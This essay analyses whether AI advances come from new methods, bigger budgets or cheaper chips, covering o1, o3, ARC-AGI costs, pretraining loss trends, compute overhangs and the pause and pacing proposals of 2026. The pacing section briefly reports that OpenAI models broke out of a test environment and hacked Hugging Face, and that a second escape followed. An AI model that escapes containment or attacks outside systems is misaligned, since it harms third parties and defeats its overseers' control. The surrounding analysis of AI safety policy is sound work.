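Reasoning models required a new idea rather than a larger budget or newly cheap resources. An earlier team with the same money could almost certainly have built one if it had known the method. GPT-4 had existed since early 2023, and R1's reinforcement learning might have cost about half a million dollars at 2023 prices. A poorer team could also have built one at the same date. DeepSeek did so within four months of o1's preview, and though DeepSeek isn't a poor team, it spent less on the reinforcement learning stage than some companies pay one engineer.

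Newly cheap resources explain o1 better than o3. OpenAI trained o3 with much the same method as o1 but ten times the compute. Chips got only about 1.14 times cheaper in the four months between the models, so on a logarithmic scale extra spending accounts for about 94% of the increase. That spending needn't have required a larger total budget. OpenAI hasn't published what o1 cost, but if its reinforcement learning cost $5 million, ten times as much would be $50 million, or 1% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. A company can free up 1% by postponing some experiments.

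GPT-5 strengthens the case for reallocation. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, in February 2025, and GPT-5 that August. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, Epoch AI argued that a dollar spent on reinforcement learning had come to improve models more than a dollar spent on pretraining. Scaling up reinforcement learning on a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and many more practice problems, and rivals were releasing models every few weeks, so OpenAI put as much reinforcement learning as it could into a smaller model. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index, three points above o3.

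OpenAI's computing bill tripled in 2025, so the company wasn't just reallocating a fixed total. The extra money went to experiments, serving customers and the new stage, while the final training run shrank. A forecaster watching only the largest training run would have seen a decline in 2025 and expected a slowdown.

The same jump may have happened again at Anthropic. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, noticed that the faster trend of 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, then began improving about twice as fast, as OpenAI's had. Many people credited the second speed-up to coding agents helping with the research, an explanation nobody had offered for the first. nostalgebraist asks why the cause couldn't simply be large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year later. The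 data for each lab are sparse, but the question is fair, because the industry as a whole did not speed up twice.

It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability at about this time, but several things had changed within a few months. Labs used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and developers spent more computing on each answer. Part of o3's gain over GPT-4o therefore came from the extra computing, which made each use more expensive. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is unlike what labs had been training for.

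### Paying for longer answers

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, put a price on this in December 2024. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o had managed about 5%. ARC Prize tested an early version of o3, which had trained on some of the public puzzles, at two levels of spending:

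| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for 100 puzzles | 33 million | 5.7 billion |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle | about $20 | about $3,500 at the same price per token |

For comparison, ARC Prize reckoned that a person would solve one of these puzzles for about $5.

The step from the first column to the second is an unusually pure case of the budget explanation. The model, method and chips were the same, and OpenAI used 172 times as much compute. This cut the error rate roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%, or about 1.6 points for each doubling of compute. Running AlphaGo on a cluster gave a similar sort of improvement, about 50 Elo points per doubling. In both cases the cheapest version already had most of the performance, and the jump from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7% can't have come mainly from the $20 spent per task.

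ARC Prize's final cost estimate for the higher setting was about $4,500 per puzzle, though it had at one point thought the figure might be as high as $30,000. In December 2025 it tested GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, a fall in cost of about 390-fold in a year. Chips became perhaps 1.5 times cheaper over the same year, which would account for 7% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from some mixture of better methods and more training. A model that has practised more on hard puzzles needs fewer attempts at each, so a lab can use more computation once, during training, and less on every question. DeepMind made the same trade between AlphaGo, which ran on 176 GPUs, and AlphaGo Zero, which ran on four TPUs.

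### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make them "blow up" and give infinite speeds. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

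That is 880,000 agent-hours, or a hundred years of uninterrupted work by one agent. OpenAI hasn't said what it cost, but we can guess from figures for its next batch of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October. Each result used an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper very roughly estimates at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. That implies $50 to $100 per million tokens. If we assume that each Navier–Stokes agent wrote a steady 50 tokens a second, together they wrote about 160 billion tokens, which would cost $8 million to $16 million. If each agent instead used computing at the same rate as a ChatGPT Pro session, the cost would be $29 million to $290 million.

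The top of that range looks too high. OpenAI's expected computing bill for 2026 comes to about $500 million every 88 hours, so a $290 million run would have used more than half of the company's computing over that time. A run costing $8 million to $16 million would have used 2 or 3%. The cost to OpenAI was lower still, because customer prices include a profit margin. Even so, OpenAI probably spent more on this one question than the amortised cost of training GPT-3.

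A larger budget alone would not have produced a run of solutions to open mathematical problems a year earlier. According to *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a report on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), OpenAI had been giving its models such problems for more than a year, but solutions began to arrive one after another only when the loss of the underlying pretrained model had fallen to about 0.76. On this account, spending on inference multiplied an ability that came from training, and ten thousand weaker agents would mostly have failed.

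The October papers suggest that the swarm soon became unnecessary for most problems. Leech and colleagues point out that a result that took three hours of computing could not have used 10,000 agents. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and says it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole exercise cost $400,000 to $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The hardest results may still be expensive. OpenAI says that one of the most important, which shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a strip where nobody had been able to exclude them, did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take that to mean that the result needed far more than three hours of computing.

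It is disputed whether OpenAI's spending was enough to find the Navier–Stokes proof or only to finish it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours measure what it took to follow someone else, which is generally less than it takes to go first.

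On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, written with heavy use of AI, that the equations can blow up with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described it on his blog. Their result is the stronger one, because a force of zero is also a smooth force. But Alpöge works at a lab with a great deal of computing, so the proof is weak evidence that a small team with little computing could have proved this without a swarm.

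### Pretraining picks up again

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures showing that pretraining was still improving, although throughout this period it had seemed to be the part of AI development that had stopped.

The measure is loss, the number that the scaling laws of 2020 describe. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over every token in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so here it is 2. OpenAI's chart plots the loss under the name log-perplexity.

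*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most seemingly separate AI techniques are ways of harnessing the same thing, a better predictor of text. Pachocki wants labs to compare their losses and agree on limits. According to 虎嗅网, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and new abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared below 0.8. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.2.

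METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, redrew the chart in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 base models (models after pretraining but before any reinforcement learning). Loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not trained on, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the lines give four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll.

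By contrast, the 2020 scaling-law formula predicts smaller improvements each year if compute grows at a steady rate. The loss falls by the same percentage every year, so the absolute drop shrinks as the loss does.

There are some doubts about the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Without a correction, the results would understate progress in the flat years, and the factor of seven would be too high. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts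 this.

The speed-up also hardly shows in the models' capabilities. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index bends at the same point. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1 in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 in March 2026, a rate of 15 points a year, compared with 14 in the preceding period. METR's researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that improving this can raise test scores while the loss barely moves. In that case, OpenAI had been advancing through reasoning while pretraining stood still, and in 2026 the gains came from pretraining instead, at about the same overall rate. Jared Kaplan, known for the scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning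 at all. He objects to using loss as a limit partly because it misses so much.

### Catching up, new chips or help from AI?

The 2020 formula can convert changes in loss into changes in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The table starts from a loss of 0.90 and assumes that methods become about 2.8 times as efficient each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source for that rate. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023.

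| | Growth in effective compute per year | Fall in loss over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows 5-fold, methods stand still | 5-fold | 0.07 |
| Methods also improve 2.8-fold | 14-fold | 0.11 |
| Methods improve twice as fast as that, 8-fold | 40-fold | 0.15 |
| METR's line to February 2026 | 1.6-fold | 0.022 |
| METR's line since then | 45-fold | 0.156 |

The formula comes from much smaller models trained on web text. For code, there may be a minimum loss that no model can get below, which would raise the compute needed. So the table is useful mainly for comparing its rows.

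In the earlier years, the loss fell at only a fifth of the rate expected from ordinary growth. Nearly all of that decline came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which lowered the loss by 0.08, more than METR's first line falls in three years. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI improved by making it larger. It later scored about the same as GPT-5.5, so OpenAI had already reached that level of loss early in 2025, before going back to smaller models.

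gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, builds an explanation on this. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described the base model of about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is right where METR's line bends. After Spud, OpenAI had both fixed its problems and accumulated far more computing than its last big pretraining run had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra leave room for that, as a large run takes three or four. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, only that it should be the hypothesis to beat, and complains that METR left it out.

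The totals favour gw. By the formula, effective compute rose about 37-fold between GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 and the figure of about 0.76 reached by September 2026. That is 2.8-fold a year, which is what Ho and colleagues would expect from better methods alone, with no growth in computing. The level OpenAI reached in 2026 is therefore unsurprising, but it is surprising that the company made no progress for so long and then made all of it in a few months.

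OpenAI's own stall would not explain a bend in other labs' curves. Anthropic published its curve on December 4, and METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, according to Techkoll. Anthropic had less to catch up on because it had made steady progress while OpenAI was flat. The two labs measure loss on different texts, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but a bend in both curves would need a shared cause.

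New chips are one possible explanation. A lab has little use for a model it can't afford to run, because customers pay for the model's answers and reinforcement learning consists mostly of running it. Very large models need a lot of fast memory within one tightly connected group of chips. Models with several trillion parameters became practical in late 2025, but only for Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI waited until later in 2026 for enough of NVIDIA's Blackwell racks, which join 72 chips into one such group. Cheaper, better-connected chips would count as a newly cheap resource, but they fit OpenAI's later models of 2026 better than the bend in February. On a chart of training compute, their effect would also look the same as higher spending.

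The other possible explanation is AI's help with research. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's agents could complete 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in March 2026 and 46% in October. Some researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra said that the key insight had come out of discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or that an idea of theirs worked only after Codex had suggested changes. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that individual researchers at Anthropic are more than twice as productive with coding agents, since contributors there merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. The third row of the table shows what would happen if methods improved twice as fast, and the result nearly matches the new trend.

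That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The bend came in February, when agents failed at three quarters of such tasks, and the research behind the first of the better models must have been done in 2025 with weaker agents. If experiments have to wait for the same chips, doubling what a researcher gets done also doesn't double the rate of discovery. Before the loss figures came out, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. AI help is more likely to have caused the later part of the fall than its beginning.

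Some improvements in methods also depend on money. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better text had made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain was 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, and text accounted for two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. The text was public, but collecting and filtering it takes work, and a lab that buys better text is spending money that a count of operations doesn't include. The choice of text also affects the measure itself, because adding more code to the training mix would lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase without making the model equally better at everything else.

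Their runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, which may be why they found less progress than Ho and colleagues did. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods whose benefit grows with the size of the run. In an example with invented numbers, a technique saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A small lab could read about such a technique and gain almost nothing from it. The gain in a large run can't be cleanly credited to either the method or the budget, since neither would have worked without the other.

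OpenAI could narrow most of these questions by adding training compute to its data. Its chart has dates on the horizontal axis, and Raschka remarks that one would like to see training compute there instead. If compute for the 2026 base models rose fortyfold in a year, then gw's catch-up or the new chips explain the bend, and the methods contributed nothing unusual. If it rose fivefold, something made pretraining research much faster, and Codex would be the first explanation to consider.

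## What each explanation implies for future overhangs

If OpenAI's pretraining gains of 2026 were a catch-up, they drew on computing power that had piled up while the company was busy with other things. People call such a stock an overhang, but they also use the word in other ways. *Taboo “compute overhang”* describes asking a few friends what a hardware overhang is. Their most common answer was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. The post rejects this meaning because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so no decision depends on whether the claim is true. It prefers to define an overhang as the extent to which labs could quickly scale up their largest training runs.

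One commenter defended a version of the older meaning of "overhang", arguing that researchers might be one or two easy insights away from building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of the mental work people do) with far less computing than today's largest runs use, and that it matters how likely this is. LessWrong's wiki page *Computing Overhang* defines the term similarly, as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. It cites a benchmark problem in production planning that became about 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Faster computers contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithms account for 61% of the speedup, the same share as in the seven years after AlexNet.

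People have also used "overhang" to mean that running a model is cheap compared with training it. According to a comment on the AI Impacts blog, nobody might have some ability before a single training run, but afterward anyone with the model's weights (its trained parameters) could run many copies of a model that has it.

The number of copies follows from the arithmetic used for GPT-3. Training takes six operations per parameter per token and running takes two, so the hardware that trained a model can process three times as many tokens in the same time. The model's size cancels out:

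copies = 3 × training tokens / (training time × tokens per second for each copy)

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. If that took a month, the same chips could afterwards write about 350,000 tokens a second, enough to run 7,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. The chips used to train a hypothetical model on 15 trillion tokens in three months could run about 116,000 copies of it at that speed. Real numbers would be lower because memory slows writing down, although this calculation also leaves out the computing used for reinforcement learning, which would raise them. OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem may have needed only 2 or 3% of the company's computing. If so, OpenAI could have run about 330,000 to 500,000 agents by stopping all its other computing.

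### Who could make the next jump, and who would notice

If jumps come from spending, the next one will come from a lab that can raise tens of billions of dollars, and outsiders will probably have some warning. Anthropic had to disclose its computing bills to list its shares. OpenAI has published the power capacity of its data centres for each of the last three years. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is also hard to hide.

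Rising spending gives less warning of a sudden advance when a lab reallocates resources it already has, as happened when OpenAI turned to reinforcement learning in 2025. A lab's total spending stays the same when it shifts chips from customers to research.

If sudden advances come from newly cheap resources, the next one could come from anyone who knows the method, and there may be no warning. The GTX 580 had been on sale for nearly two years when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, and no one could have predicted from its price what the Toronto team would do with two of them.

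The size of such a jump depends on how much hardware is idle, and at the moment there seems to be little. Epoch AI found demand for tokens growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and chip rents rose in 2026. Gaming cards are a possible reserve, but their price advantage over data-centre chips in 2020 was about 11-fold when tensor cores are counted for both. Even if a lab could capture that whole advantage, it would equal about a year and a half of growth in training compute at the recent rate of fivefold a year.

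A better method has no such limit, as DeepSeek's cheap reinforcement learning stage showed. A commenter on the *Taboo* post says people use "overhang" to discuss, among other things, whether a breakthrough needs one of the top labs or could come from "a couple hackers in a garage". The answer also determines how well a government could control AI by controlling chips. Chip controls would work fairly well if advances depend on money, because few organisations can buy a hundred thousand chips, but badly if advances depend on a cheap method.

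### How much spending headroom is left

At the end of 2025, the five best-known AI labs together probably had less than half of the AI computing power in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The labs inside Google and Meta each used perhaps half of their parent company's chips. The remaining computing power went to smaller developers, people running open models, and jobs that have little to do with chatbots, such as ranking posts in Instagram feeds.

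These estimates depend on how long a chip takes to go from sale to use. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. Contracts for chips that don't exist yet take much longer to fill, and the large expansions that Anthropic agreed with Amazon and Google in April 2026 will arrive over several years.

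Epoch AI worked out how fast OpenAI and Anthropic could use up the room left to increase their share of the world's AI computing. If the two hold 20% of the total and quadruple their own computing every year while the world's total triples, their share grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. If the world's total grows slightly faster, at 3.3-fold a year as Emberson estimated, their share takes 3.6 years to double and about seven to reach 80%.

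After that, the labs can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. To keep up fourfold growth, spending on AI chips and data centres would have to rise 2.7-fold to 3.1-fold a year, depending on how quickly chips improve. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would pass $7 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of American GDP. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up the whole economy.

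Spending on a single training run has more room to jump. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If it put three months of that spending into one run, the run would cost $12.5 billion, 25 times as much as Grok 4, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's cost table. Training costs have recently grown 3.5-fold a year, so that run would be two and a half years ahead of the trend. The real jump would be smaller, because 2026's largest runs have surely cost more than Grok 4, and OpenAI would have to shut off ChatGPT and stop all other research to put that much computing into one run. Tripling the share of research computing that goes to final runs, which was a tenth in 2024, is more realistic and would put a run less than a year ahead.

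If OpenAI could also take over every other AI chip in the world, that would add a factor of about 7 to 10, since it had 10 to 15% of them at the end of 2025. The combined jump of 170 to 250 times is still only a little over four years of growth. In 2020, by contrast, the big technology companies could easily have afforded a run 100 times the size of GPT-3, as Jones pointed out.

A lab with money can suddenly increase its computing power by taking over chips that are already running. This is faster than ordering new ones, but it depends on another lab giving them up. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to its rival xAI, and part of a second site. The price was up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic's entire computing bill for 2025.

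A secret government project is the other way to get a budget nobody expects. Shah's figure of $1 trillion for a five-year American project was 10,000 times the cost of AI projects at the time, but private spending has grown so much that it is now only 20 times OpenAI's computing bill for 2026. That bill has been tripling each year, so the project would be less than three years ahead. It would also need about $200 billion of chips and buildings a year, around a fifth of what the whole industry spends, and the chip makers' other customers would notice the shortage. A government could get chips faster by requisitioning them from private data centres, but it could hardly do that in secret.

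### Do crowded fields jump?

The underlying question in Christiano and Yudkowsky's argument over Go, described earlier, was whether a jump like this could matter for the whole world. Christiano claims that in fields with a lot of spending and impact, most progress is gradual by most measures. When many people work on a problem, somebody finds each improvement soon after it becomes possible. Easy improvements can accumulate if only a few people are working on it, so one team can make several at once.

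New technologies fit this account because they usually start out worse than what they replace. Christiano's examples include solar power, digital computers and deep learning. In large fields, people notice a promising technology and invest in it before it overtakes the old one, so outsiders can watch its performance catch up. Apparently sudden arrivals more often come from private projects that worked for years before announcing anything, and Christiano thought such projects were becoming rarer.

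Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until a superhuman AI killed everyone. He thought regulation would keep early AI out of much of the economy, so a smooth rise in its usefulness might never show up. He also pointed to startups, which often succeed where large companies with far more money have failed. If rich companies found every improvement promptly, there would be little left for startups to find.

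Christiano's side could answer that one should average over all startups, including the many that fail. A critic then raised the harder problem that the prediction depends on how broadly one defines a field. A fair number of people were working on flight in 1903 if balloons and airships count, but few were working on heavier-than-air machines. After any surprise, a defender of gradual progress can say that the winning idea belonged to a small, neglected field. Defining fields broadly makes progress look smooth because many small fields average out, but a single narrow field can matter more than all the others, as the atomic bomb did.

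Christiano wasn't very confident either. In the same discussion he gave about a 30% chance that the world economy would double within one year before it had first doubled over four years, and a 10 to 20% chance of something like Yudkowsky's scenario.

The AI record since 2012 mostly favours Christiano on the size of the jumps. AlexNet was about four years ahead on a weak trend and o3 about two and a half. AlphaGo Zero came closest to a ten-year jump, in a game that few people were paid to work on. The record is better for Yudkowsky on whether people with money find every opportunity. Facebook had enough chips to train something like GPT-3 two years before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's own pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and early 2026 even though the company had billions of dollars. People still miss things in a crowded field, but they seem to miss them for two or three years at a time,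 so the catch-up is modest.

### A two-year pause, worked through

A pause on large training runs would create an overhang, whether deliberately or as a side effect. AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens when labs start again. In one, progress resumes at the old rate, so a two-year pause delays progress by two years. In the other, the pause doesn't affect the underlying curve, and labs catch up to it. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere in between.

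Suppose a law forbids any training run larger than the current record for two years and then expires. If chips get 1.3 times cheaper each year, the same budget buys 1.3², or about 1.7, times as much computing at the end. If budgets also grow 2.4-fold a year, the first run afterwards could be 1.7 × 5.8, or nearly 10, times larger than the record. Those rates are fairly old. With the newest ones, 1.49-fold for chips and 3.5-fold for training costs, the catch-up is 2.2-fold from chips alone and 27-fold with budgets. Without the pause, training runs growing fivefold a year would have become 25 times larger, so on the newest rates labs would catch up fully.

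That assumes unspent budgets can be saved and used later, but a large run also needs chips that somebody has built. The world's AI computing stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the last year's chips make up about 70% of it. If sales stay flat in dollars, each year's chips still add 1.49 times as much computing power as the previous year's, and after two years the stock is 1 + 1.04 + 1.55, or 3.6 times its starting size. If spending falls by half at the start and stays there, the stock grows 2.3-fold over the same period. The table assumes that labs keep the same share of the stock, and converts each catch-up into the years it would take at fivefold annual growth.

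| What happens during the two years | First run afterwards, against the old record | Growth recovered | Delay left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip building stops | 1 | none | 2 years |
| Chips improve 1.3-fold a year, budgets stand still | 1.7 times | 0.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Chips improve 1.49-fold a year, budgets stand still | 2.2 times | 0.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Spending on new chips halves | 2.3 times | 0.5 years | 1.5 years |
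| Spending on new chips stays flat | 3.6 times | 0.8 years | 1.2 years |
| Chips improve 1.3-fold, budgets grow 2.4-fold | 9.7 times | 1.4 years | 0.6 years |
| The world's AI computing keeps growing 3.3-fold | 11 times | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Chips improve 1.49-fold, budgets grow 3.5-fold | 27 times | 2 years | none |

Spending accounts for nearly all of the difference between the rows. If growth came mainly from cheaper chips, a pause would delay AI by most of the pause's length, because chips improve slowly. If it came mainly from larger budgets, the delay would be easier to undo but harder to predict, because investors could keep paying for data centres or stop.

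The evidence is mixed on whether budgets would build up during a pause. *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) argues that a coordinated slowdown could ease labs' finances, because they now have to pay for successive research cycles while also buying hardware for their customers. That would let budgets build up. But AI stocks were falling before anyone had paused. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an October estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion from it. The following month, a crash erased about $3 trillion of market value. Investors who already doubt that AI will be profitable might not fund two more years of chips for training runs that are illegal.

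If research on smaller models continues during the pause, better methods make the jump larger. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.8-fold a year, two years of progress multiplies effective compute by 7.8, which raises the largest catch-up in the table to about 210-fold. The delay hardly changes, because methods would have improved without the pause too.

A 27-fold increase in compute has precedent, since GPT-4 used 67 times as much as GPT-3, but an increase that large starting from today's models would be new.

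### Does pausing make things worse?

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), signed by Altman, gave the compute overhang as a reason to build AGI sooner. It said many people at OpenAI thought AGI would be safest if it arrived early and the takeoff, the progress from the first AGI to much more powerful successors, was slow. An earlier arrival would leave less of a compute overhang, and a slow takeoff would give people time to learn from real systems how to make them safe.

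This argument seems to be about running copies of a system as well as training it. If researchers stopped for ten years, hardware might improve so much that a system which now needs a huge data centre would fit on a small cluster. The first AGI could then multiply almost at once. The argument supports writing the software early, but not making chips faster. OpenAI has since promised to spend $856 billion on computing, which adds to the computing power that would be available when any later pause ended.

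*Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024), a LessWrong post, distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The weaker claim is that an overhang makes a pause less helpful than it looks. The stronger claim is that a pause does net harm. This also requires assuming that most progress on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) comes from studying models close to superhuman level, and that the rebound after the pause is so fast that researchers end up with less time at each level of capability.

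Suppose that without a pause, labs would take 24 months to get from today's models to models 25 times larger, and safety researchers could study every model along the way. If labs pause for two years and then catch up completely in six months, the larger models arrive at month 30. The pause delays them by six months but cuts the time researchers have with intermediate models from 24 months to six. If chip building also stops during the pause, the larger models arrive at month 48, and researchers still get 24 months with the intermediate models.

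The post gives reasons to doubt that the fast rebound would happen. A pause would reduce demand for chips, so companies would invest less in designing and making them, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these inputs depend on one another and have to improve one after another. The post also argues that the stronger claim assumes a side effect outweighs the main effect, which sometimes happens but needs good evidence.

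A commenter gave a very different calculation for a three-year pause. If NVIDIA released three generations of gaming cards, each four times better than the last, a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing. Algorithms would improve at least as fast, for a combined gain of 4,096-fold, and a conservative doubling of budgets each year would raise the total to about 32,000-fold. The hardware and algorithm figures are too generous. Chips improve 3.3-fold in three years at Epoch AI's rate, and methods improve 22-fold at Ho and colleagues' rate. With the same budget growth, the total is about 580-fold, which is large but far below the roughly 2,700-fold that three years of uninterrupted growth would give.

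The commenter also makes a better point, that chip makers have many customers besides the few labs that train the largest models, so a pause wouldn't remove most of the demand. For a rough estimate based on the shares reported above, suppose the top five labs use 45% of the world's AI computing and put two thirds of it into research. A ban on all their research would remove 30% of the demand. A ban on only the largest final runs, which took between 10 and 23% of research computing at the companies Denain and Wu studied, would remove 3 to 7%. A limited pause would have little direct effect on chip sales, but it could still reduce them indirectly, because companies buy chips now for the demand they expect in several years.

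Several readers thought governments would agree only to a limited pause, and one guessed that such a pause would create 90% of the overhang problem. The estimate above supports that guess. The post's reply is strongest for a thorough pause that stops research as well as training, because then most inputs slow down together.

The history of other technologies may indicate how fast labs would use up an overhang. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) looked for technologies that people had held back and that then leapt to where they would otherwise have been. His short answer was "No". Commenters on the post discussed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s, when treaties limited warships. Data on total tonnage from 1865 to 2011 seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for any other great power.

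AI offers two better cases, though neither was a deliberate pause. If Epoch AI is right that labs had an overhang between 2010 and 2018, they took about six years to use it up, with compute doubling every few months. OpenAI caught up faster in pretraining, making up the progress it had missed since GPT-4 in well under a year. But OpenAI had worked on the problem and kept buying chips throughout, so its recovery shows what the end of a limited pause would look like, not a thorough one. OpenAI is also only one lab, and if every lab came out of a pause together, they would be competing for the same chips.

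### The pacing proposals of late 2026

OpenAI had already made two short pauses by the time labs began proposing to slow down. In August 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped some training after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Its largest reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued. In September it paused work on its most capable models again after another escape. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows only about 6% in two weeks, so pauses this short leave almost no overhang.

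*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that labs must slow the rate at which models improve so that safety work can keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and Amodei thinks labs can build it safely. Instead it proposes a law with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab couldn't use a much stronger new model to improve the next ones. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days as an experiment. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors didn't seem to see delays of this length as a threat.

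A waiting period limits the feedback from better models to faster research, and leaves training budgets alone. Its effect is therefore modest:

| Measure | Effect in the AI Futures Project's model |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | AI fully automates AI research about 2 months later and nearly all office work 3.5 to 5 months later |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks and 4 weeks later |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | dangerous abilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |

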